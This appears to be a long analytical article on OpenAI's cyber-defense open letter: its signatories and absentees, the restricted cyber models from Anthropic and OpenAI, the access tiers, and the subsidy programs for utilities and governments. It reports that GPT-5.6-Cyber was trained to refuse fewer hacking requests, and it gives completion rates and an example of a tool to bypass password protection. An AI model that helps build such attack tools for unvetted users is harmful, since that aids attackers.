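Anthropic's program came first. On 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 outside partners would use Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic did not plan to release generally, to search for flaws in important software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain such software also got access, but the announcement did not name them.

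Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced.

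OpenAI named its partners nine days later, listing 17 companies that had "signed up to support these efforts" and four initial recipients of a $10 million grant program. Three of those four, Socket, Calif and Trail of Bits, later signed the letter, and Semgrep did not. OpenAI did not say which of the 17 could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, its specialized model at the time. flyingpenguin states that six of the companies that did not sign had access to it, which is probably true, but the announcement does not confirm it.

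OpenAI later brought this program under the name Daybreak. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced its two tiers on 10 August, which differ in how much hacking the models will help with. OpenAI's software may block a request before the model answers, or the model may refuse it. Daybreak Blue relaxes the blocking for GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse less often.

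OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber and Sol on requests such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them, while Sol completed 2% with Blue access and 1.5% without it. In one published example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to help with a request for a tool that bypasses the prompts protecting stored passwords on Apple's computers and decrypts a browser's cookies.

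Those figures measure willingness more than skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on OpenAI's test of finding flaws and writing reports about them, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders, including for finding vulnerabilities and checking patches, so an organization without Red access can still do much of what the letter recommends.

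Anthropic has since adopted tiers too. On 6 October it announced three levels of access for qualifying security professionals and said Glasswing's existing members would move to the level called Specialized Access.

### The overlap, name by name

| Named in April as a partner in | On the 128-name list | Not on it |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs | Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks | JPMorgan, Nvidia |
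| Trusted Access for Cyber only | Citi, Cloudflare, Oracle, SpecterOps, U.S. Bank, Zscaler | Bank of America, BlackRock, BNY, Goldman Sachs, iVerify, Morgan Stanley |
| Project Glasswing only | Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft | Apple, the Linux Foundation |
| **Total** | **13** | **10** |

Nine of OpenAI's 17 partners signed, as did seven of Anthropic's 11. flyingpenguin counts eight signers for Glasswing, Anthropic's program, because it includes Anthropic itself. Since Anthropic runs the program, its signature is not a good test of whether the program's users support it.

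The table follows the lists published in April, which were incomplete. BNY could go in the top row, because its chief executive, Robin Vince, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the bank had early access to both companies' models. U.S. Bank may have been a late addition to OpenAI's list, since SecurityBrief UK named only the other 16 companies. Without U.S. Bank, OpenAI's partners would have split eight to eight.

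According to IDM, all 13 were still on the list when it reached 156 names. Some of the ten could have joined by then, but none of the additions that reporters identified was an early-access partner.

Among the 23 partners, signing varied more by industry than by program. Only two of the eight financial companies signed, compared with 11 of the other 15.

OpenAI gave nine large British banks, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide, access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to National Technology News' *OpenAI opens cyber AI model to major UK banks*. NatWest and Santander already had access. Of these five banks, only Nationwide is on the 128-name list.

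Most large banks that neither AI company had named in April also did not sign. flyingpenguin's own table of absentees includes Wells Fargo, Deutsche Bank and UBS. Big banks' opinions of the restricted models therefore probably had little to do with their absence. Banks may be slow to approve public statements or prefer to speak through industry bodies. The Clearing House, which JPMorgan partly owns, did sign.

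The 23 were also a tiny part of the programs by the time of the letter. On 3 September, OpenAI said that 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak. Even if all 156 signatories had been among them, fewer than one in ten would have signed. Such a low share would not suggest a mass rejection of Daybreak, and the share of the 23 that signed, 13, is high by comparison.

### Does the split count against the letter?

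flyingpenguin makes its argument under the heading "The cartel thing again". The companies already inside the programs, it says, "are split on whether to ask governments" to speed up their expansion.

That claim depends on the blog's unsupported use of the word "declined". Even a real refusal would be hard to interpret, because the letter contains many requests. A bank might support wider access but not want to tell governments to "impose costs on attackers", or it might not want to advertise OpenAI.

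An early partner could also have a selfish reason not to sign. If a bank can search its software with a model that its competitors lack, it loses some of that advantage when governments help them get access. There is no evidence that any of the ten reasoned this way. But a satisfied partner might decline as readily as a dissatisfied one, so governments could not judge from a refusal alone whether the programs were worth expanding.

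The ten were already cooperating with the AI companies. Vince told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted feedback and real-world testing from the institutions with early access. That work is more practical than signing the letter, and closer to what the signatories recommend. A company like BNY also had little to gain from signing, since it already had the models and their developers' attention.

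British banks could not use Mythos, and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that this left them unable to test their own systems with it. OpenAI then offered its own model to nine of the banks. That looks like ordinary competition for customers, and "cartel" is the wrong word for at least this part of what happened, because competitors in a cartel agree to hold back supply.

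The companies also do not decide alone how far access spreads. IDM, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had limited wider access to their most capable cyber tools at the Trump administration's request. Asking governments to "expedite" expansion makes more sense if a government was helping to slow it. The conflict of interest remains, but the request was not necessarily a disguised sales pitch.

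### Nvidia, the Linux Foundation and Apple

Nvidia had its own project, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Mistral and Cohere had also joined. Nvidia started it with 36 other companies on 27 July, a month before the letter, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Forms AI Safety Alliance Following OpenAI Cyberattack*. Nvidia's published list of partners has since grown to more than 60. It includes many of the letter's signatories, such as Visa, Okta and Zscaler, as well as SpaceXAI, which Ynetnews had noted was absent from the letter.

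Nvidia may have felt that it had already contributed, especially since it had also signed July's letter on open-weight models. Like AMD and Broadcom, it sells chips to OpenAI, so not every OpenAI supplier signed.

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports Linux and many other open-source projects, is in some ways the most surprising absence. The signatories ask AI companies to share tools and threat assessments with open-source maintainers, who look after freely available code. Mythos had found a way to combine several flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Anthropic had also donated $2.5 million through the foundation to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF.

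The foundation therefore had an interest in the subject and a working relationship with one of the signatories. It is also listed as a partner in Nvidia's alliance, so it was willing to support a joint effort on AI and security. It probably did not sign partly because OpenAI mostly gathered companies. flyingpenguin could verify only one nonprofit among the signatories, the Center for Internet Security.

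Apple also had good reason to care about AI cyber defense. It makes a major operating system and a major browser, so some of the flaws Mythos found were presumably in its software. OpenAI had used an attack on Apple's password protection to show what Daybreak Red could do. Nothing connects that demonstration with Apple's absence from the letter, though it may have annoyed the company.

Apple also did not sign an earlier agreement, the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud, announced at a United Nations summit in Vienna. The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* called Apple and TikTok "notably absent", a phrase Ynetnews later used for Meta and xAI.

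Apple's two absences are not enough to show that it avoids joint statements, and The Next Web did not report whether anyone had invited Apple. The accord also required more than OpenAI's letter did. Its members agreed to share information about scammers through a system Google built, and a company could object to that on technical or legal grounds that would not apply to an open letter.

Apple's record on cooperation is mixed. It did not sign the letter, but it was a named launch partner in Project Glasswing, alongside Google and Microsoft. Meta joined OpenAI in the scams accord but did not appear on OpenAI's cyber letter. A company's presence on one of these lists is a poor predictor of whether it will be on the next.

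### Who can take access away

flyingpenguin has a better point about dependence. An organization that builds its defenses around a restricted model needs the developer's approval for as long as it uses that model. OpenAI decides who qualifies for Daybreak, and its OpenAI help page on eligibility warns that "approval is not automatic". The factors include identity checks, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last of these leaves OpenAI a good deal of room for judgment.

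In August, some individual users lost Daybreak Blue. OpenAI said it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologized for what it called its own error. Users could apply again under the current rules, but OpenAI did not promise to restore their access, and it does not allow appeals against a failed verification.

One user described the result on OpenAI's community forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*. The user had been approved for more than a month, reapplied on the advice of OpenAI's support staff, and was then told that the account was ineligible or the identity check had failed. According to a second thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, support staff could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. The two threads share much of their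 text, so one person probably wrote both.

OpenAI's wording suggests that it approved these users by mistake and removed their access to correct the error. If so, "technical issue" is accurate but not very informative. OpenAI may have had good reasons to reject some of them, since a model with fewer safeguards is dangerous if misused. But a legitimate researcher rejected by mistake would have had no way to challenge the decision.

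None of this helps explain why JPMorgan or Goldman Sachs did not sign. The removals affected individual accounts, and large companies arrange access through their own contacts at OpenAI. Smaller organizations have more to worry about, because a two-person security team that loses access during an incident cannot easily rebuild its work around another model.

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with members from government and business might eventually be the best home for such work. The letter does not propose one. It also does not ask for published admission rules or a way to appeal when a company refuses or withdraws access. Either of these measures would have made the request to governments look less like a request to help particular suppliers.

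### The product that flyingpenguin recommends

Wirken is the gateway that flyingpenguin wants defenders to run themselves. It sits between their systems and the AI model, keeps passwords away from the model and records what the model does.

Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the blog flyingpenguin (*All posts by Davi Ottenheimer*), appears to have a stake in Wirken. The software directory Ecosyste.ms lists a home page for Wirken on a domain containing his surname, and the only organization it found contributing code is Ottenheimer GmbH. His post includes Wirken among the AI security companies that did not sign the letter but does not mention this connection.

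Wirken is free and open source, so Ottenheimer earns no license fee when somebody installs it. Still, he had a reason to prefer this solution and did not disclose it in his post, which criticizes the signatories for recommending what they sell. He was also skeptical of the restricted models. In another post he mocked Anthropic's claims for Mythos, quoting Daniel Stenberg of the open-source project cURL, who wrote that its report on his software "felt like nothing".

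A stake in the product does not make the argument for gateways wrong. Control over credentials and logs is useful whichever model an organization uses, and a gateway makes it easier to switch models when a supplier withdraws access. But a gateway cannot provide access to a model that the model's developer withholds, so a water utility running Wirken would still need OpenAI's approval to use GPT-5.6-Cyber. Without that approval, the utility would have to use public models or run an open-weight one itself, as Hugging Face did with GLM 5.2 after the July breach.

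The post's claim that a water utility "can run them today" also deserves some caution. An automated security check on 23 April scored Wirken 6.2 out of 10. It found five known vulnerabilities and no sign that a second person had approved any of the 23 code changes it examined. The public code repository was a month old then, and later versions may be better. A utility with one or two technical staff would still have to install the gateway, choose a model and keep both up to date.

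## Hospitals, water utilities and governments

The signatories say hospitals, water treatment plants and "the infrastructure that powers the internet" are at risk. The list of 128 names includes operators of internet infrastructure, but no hospital, water utility, power company or government body. The signatory closest to public services is the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps American states and towns defend their computers.

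A week after publishing the letter, OpenAI offered many of these missing organizations subsidized access to its models.

### The internet companies that did sign

| Named as at risk | Signatories on the 128-name list | Examples flyingpenguin found missing from the 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | None | HCA, Kaiser, Mayo, Ascension, Britain's NHS |
| Water treatment plants | None | American Water, Veolia, Suez |
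| Internet infrastructure | Deutsche Telekom, Lumen, Equinix, Akamai, Cloudflare | AT&T, Verizon, BT, Orange, Vodafone |

flyingpenguin claims that there were no signatories from "any of the three named victim sectors" and no operator of the internet's backbone. That is wrong, as the blog's own table of sectors shows. The blog applies the letter's phrase about internet infrastructure to telecom companies, where it lists Deutsche Telekom and Lumen as signatories, and to companies that deliver web pages, where it lists Cloudflare and Akamai.

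Lumen runs a "backbone", the long-distance fiber that carries traffic between other companies' networks. Deutsche Telekom does the same and also connects millions of homes and phones. Equinix operates data centers where networks connect to each other. Akamai and Cloudflare store copies of websites close to their visitors and absorb attacks on those sites. The large cloud companies could reasonably belong in this group too, since so many websites run on their computers.

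AT&T and Verizon are the most obvious absences from the 128-name version. Both were victims of Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government has linked to China. According to the blog flyingpenguin, the group was inside their networks for a year, and the first reports of the campaign also named Lumen. Lumen signed, so embarrassment about Salt Typhoon can't fully explain why the other two didn't. T-Mobile US, also on the blog's list of absentees, is majority-owned by Deutsche Telekom, which signed.

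### Why no hospital or water utility signed

flyingpenguin sees only two possibilities. Either OpenAI never asked the hospitals and utilities, which would make the letter a sales pitch "dressed as a coalition", or they declined because they did not believe the forecast.

The second possibility is hard to reconcile with the attacks that had just hit water utilities. In July, suspected Iran-linked attackers hit drinking water and wastewater systems in at least 12 US states, the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported. In many cases they locked operators out of their own networks, and several places temporarily lost their water supply. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, put the number of breached water utilities at more than 100. Neither report says the attackers used AI, so the attacks don't prove the letter's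 forecast, but few water managers would have needed persuading that the danger was real.

Small size better explains why most of them didn't sign. The United States has about 50,000 community drinking water systems, and 91% serve small and rural communities, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Nearly 100 small water utilities seek free cybersecurity monitoring* (2026). Local governments, which own many of these systems, are also short of staff. StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* cites a 2024 survey in which 80% of respondents had fewer than five dedicated security employees. A town with one computer technician probably never saw OpenAI's page. Even if it had, it would have had little reason to bring a technology company's open letter to its council.

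That does not explain why American Water, Duke Energy and HCA did not sign, since they are large companies with lawyers and communications departments. OpenAI also had contacts at utilities. It reported on 3 September that it had held a gathering of utility companies that week, its second, with participants from 40 states and the District of Columbia that together served more than half of the US population. Only fairly large utilities could serve so many people. OpenAI did not say when it held the first gathering, but it had also offered help to states and utilities after the water attacks, so it was probably talking to some of them while it was collecting signatures.

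Industry bodies could have signed on behalf of the small operators. The National Rural Water Association represents small water systems, and hospitals share threat information through Health-ISAC. Neither is a known signatory. But a week after the letter, Health-ISAC's security chief, Errol Weiss, welcomed OpenAI's subsidies, telling Cybersecurity Dive that they could help where help was "needed most".

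So flyingpenguin's first possibility, that OpenAI didn't ask, is more plausible than its second. OpenAI seems to have recruited mainly among its customers, suppliers and partners, and large utilities may also have been reluctant to draw attention to their own weaknesses. Even if OpenAI left hospitals and utilities out, the letter could still be right about what they need. But nobody who runs a waterworks had publicly endorsed its recommendations, and a waterworks manager might have put new staff or replacement equipment ahead of access to an AI model.

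### Governments as the audience

Governments had a simpler reason not to sign, because much of the letter is addressed to them, including a request to finance ministries for money. Public agencies also tend to avoid endorsing companies' products, and the letter asks them to speed up programs that OpenAI and Anthropic run.

OpenAI seems to have hoped some government bodies would sign. By 29 August it was inviting readers to join "organizations across industry and government", but the list saved on 27 August included no government bodies, and none is known to have signed since.

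flyingpenguin also asks why the signatories left governments out of the list of victims. In practice they treat local governments much like victims, since they want them to receive defensive AI alongside hospitals and water utilities. A town hall is therefore one of the intended beneficiaries, while national governments are expected to pay.

Raphael Satter of Reuters asked for comment from the White House and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main US agency for civilian cyber defense, but neither replied immediately. Agencies often miss reporters' deadlines, so this reveals little about their opinion of the letter.

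Crellin quotes a June warning from the Five Eyes agencies: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Five governments had thus publicly accepted something close to the letter's forecast two months before OpenAI published it, so their absence from the list of signatories does not suggest that they doubted the forecast.

The US advisory on Siemens industrial controllers appeared shortly before the letter. SiliconANGLE dated it 18 August, but the National Security Agency's announcement is dated 19 August. NSA (2026) adds that the attackers disguised their AI-written scripts as ordinary monitoring tools and were developing ways to attack the controllers. The targets included water treatment and energy companies, factories, chemical plants and food producers. The announcement does not mention hospitals.

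The agencies described reconnaissance and preparation rather than damage, and they warned that attacks on such controllers extended well beyond Siemens equipment. They recommended patches, strong access controls, better monitoring and, where possible, disconnecting the controllers from the internet. Most of these steps are also in the letter's advice to "every organization", and a utility could take all of them without access to a restricted AI model.

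The signatories want governments to coordinate cyber defense nationally, but they do not mention that the US government had been cutting CISA, the agency best placed to do so. CISA's staff fell by about a third in 2025, according to Satter. The signatories may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Trump administration, or they may have written in general terms because they were addressing many governments. Congress could have acted more easily on a request to restore CISA's staff than on a request to "fund cyber defense".

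In Europe, some of the letter's requests were about to become law. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence* (Constantin, 2026), a report for The Next Web published the same day as the letter, pointed out that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would start requiring 24-hour vulnerability reports on 11 September. Companies that make software and connected devices would have to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Constantin wrote that the act would make "much of" what the signatories wanted mandatory from that date. This is somewhat too strong, because under the act as adopted in 2024, wider duties such as designing products securely and fixing their flaws begin only in December 2027.

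Constantin also reported that three member states were two years late with NIS2, the directive meant to coordinate governments and industry on cybersecurity. Neither law gives a small waterworks the money or staff to comply, so the letter's request for public funding would still matter in Europe.

### The Center for Internet Security

The Center for Internet Security (2026), or CIS, publishes widely used security standards, including the CIS Critical Security Controls, a list of recommended protections. It also runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns US state and local bodies about attacks and helps them respond. MS-ISAC's members include utilities, public hospitals, schools and police departments. CIS therefore knows the problems of the organizations missing from the list of signatories better than almost any other signatory. But CIS signed only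 for itself, so a hospital's membership in MS-ISAC does not mean that the hospital endorses the letter.

For more than 20 years, federal money allowed MS-ISAC to offer free membership. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) reports that the government announced a $10 million cut in March 2025 and that MS-ISAC relied on emergency funding until the end of September. CISA (2025) described this as the "planned end" of its agreement with CIS and promised state and local governments grants, free security scans and regional advisers instead. Cybersecurity Dive wrote in June 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had "abruptly canceled" the money. The agreement may have had a planned end date, but the March cut made events less orderly than CISA's account suggests.

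MS-ISAC began charging fees, and its membership collapsed:

| | When federal funding ended | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Member organizations | 18,574 | 5,618 |
| States and territories | 56 | 23 |

Washington State blamed its budget deficit for its departure, which affected nearly 500 local bodies, but Kentucky left after reviewing its security programs and deciding that membership was not worth the price. CIS's president, John Gilligan, called keeping almost half of the states a "huge success", given how little time the states had to find the money. CIS still charges a reduced fee or nothing to 254 of its 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million.

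flyingpenguin argues that when the signatories ask governments to fund cyber defense, "starting with essential services", they are making CIS's "own budget request". CIS certainly stood to gain. If Congress gave towns money for security, some would spend it on MS-ISAC fees. Another request, which the blog does not quote, fits CIS even better: the signatories want governments to strengthen "existing government and industry channels" for sharing information about threats. MS-ISAC is one of those channels, and Senator Mark Warner had already drafted a bill to restore its federal funding.

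Still, the charge of self-interest is weaker against CIS than against most of the vendors. CIS is a nonprofit, and in 2025 it spent about $1 million a month of its own money to keep MS-ISAC going. The funding it lost had also paid for the kind of help that the signatories say hospitals and towns need. The signatories did not use the collapse in membership as evidence, though it would have been strong support for the letter, since thousands of public bodies lost a defensive service just as the danger was growing.

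### Daybreak for Frontline Defenders

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced the $1 billion program on 3 September at a summit for 300 security leaders at the company's headquarters, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI gave priority to water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, and small banks, but also included nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software. It wants these defenders to use its models to review old code, investigate suspicious activity and test fixes.

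OpenAI had tried something similar on a much smaller scale. After the water attacks, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free model use, access to Daybreak and technical help. It says teams used this support to check their code and settings and repair flaws while the water kept running. OpenAI did not name the utilities or say how many took part, so outsiders can't check how well the help worked.

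The new program includes a six-month pilot with MS-ISAC. A first group of public bodies and water systems will receive Daybreak access, training and hands-on help. CIS says the participants will vary in size, region and experience, and that the pilot will produce guidance for others. Neither partner's announcement gives the number of participants or says whether OpenAI is paying CIS. CIS, like several of the security vendors, was about to become OpenAI's partner when it signed the letter. The two organizations announced the pilot a week later, so they had probably already been planning it.

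The training may matter more than the free access. Axios cautioned that many of these organizations also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect. An AI model might find a flaw in a pump controller within minutes, but someone still has to know whether the pump can be safely switched off for the repair.

OpenAI's target for the program is a poor measure of success. It wants defenders to use up the $1 billion in about six months, so heavy use of its products would meet the target even if defenders fixed nothing. In the letter, OpenAI and the other signatories recommended better measures to security companies, such as the number of organizations protected and whether the fixes worked. As of early December, halfway through the period, OpenAI does not appear to have published results on either measure.

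OpenAI did make further offers to governments. On 10 September, its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government. Federal agencies pay half price for usage and no license fee, which is normally $15 per user per month. OpenAI extended the same terms to state, local and tribal governments. The terms give governments some of the access the signatories had requested and give OpenAI many potential long-term customers.

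On 23 September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to the government of Ukraine for defending civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's national response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospital systems and energy companies.

### Help from other organizations

Anthropic committed up to $15 million to a program to help state, local, tribal and territorial governments close funding gaps and protect vulnerable systems. California and Texas had already joined when StateScoop reported the launch in *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Anthropic's commitment is at most 1.5% of what OpenAI promised, although OpenAI's program also covers utilities, small banks and defenders outside the United States.

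The most specific commitment since August is a $10 million foundation, announced on 20 October, to help up to 500 American water, electricity and gas utilities for free. Accenture, which signed the letter, announced it with the industrial security company Dragos and the SANS Institute, neither of which is known to have signed. Dragos supplies software that shows a utility which devices are on its network and how to deal with their weaknesses. Accenture installs and supports the software, and SANS trains the utility's staff in security.

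Any utility with annual revenue below $100 million can apply, which the organizers say covers 97% of utilities. The offer averages $20,000 per utility if all 500 places are filled. Even if all of them went to drinking water systems, the foundation would reach only about 1% of those in the country. But the offer includes the installation work and industrial expertise that small utilities are least likely to have, which Dragos is contributing without having signed OpenAI's letter.

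The White House has chosen Texas to lead a pilot for defending water systems, according to *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*, from the Texas Cyber Command (TXCC), a state agency. The agency's chief, Timothy White, hopes other states will copy the project if it succeeds.

*Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) describes rural water utilities as some of the country's most vulnerable operators of critical infrastructure. Small utilities have also been seeking help from the Water Watch Center, which the National Rural Water Association runs with DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project that grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference. Industrial Cyber Brief reported that the first utilities were receiving round-the-clock monitoring, and that nearly 100 had contacted the center between August and late November. That is about one for every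 450 small drinking water systems in the country, even though the service is free and many of them already know the association.
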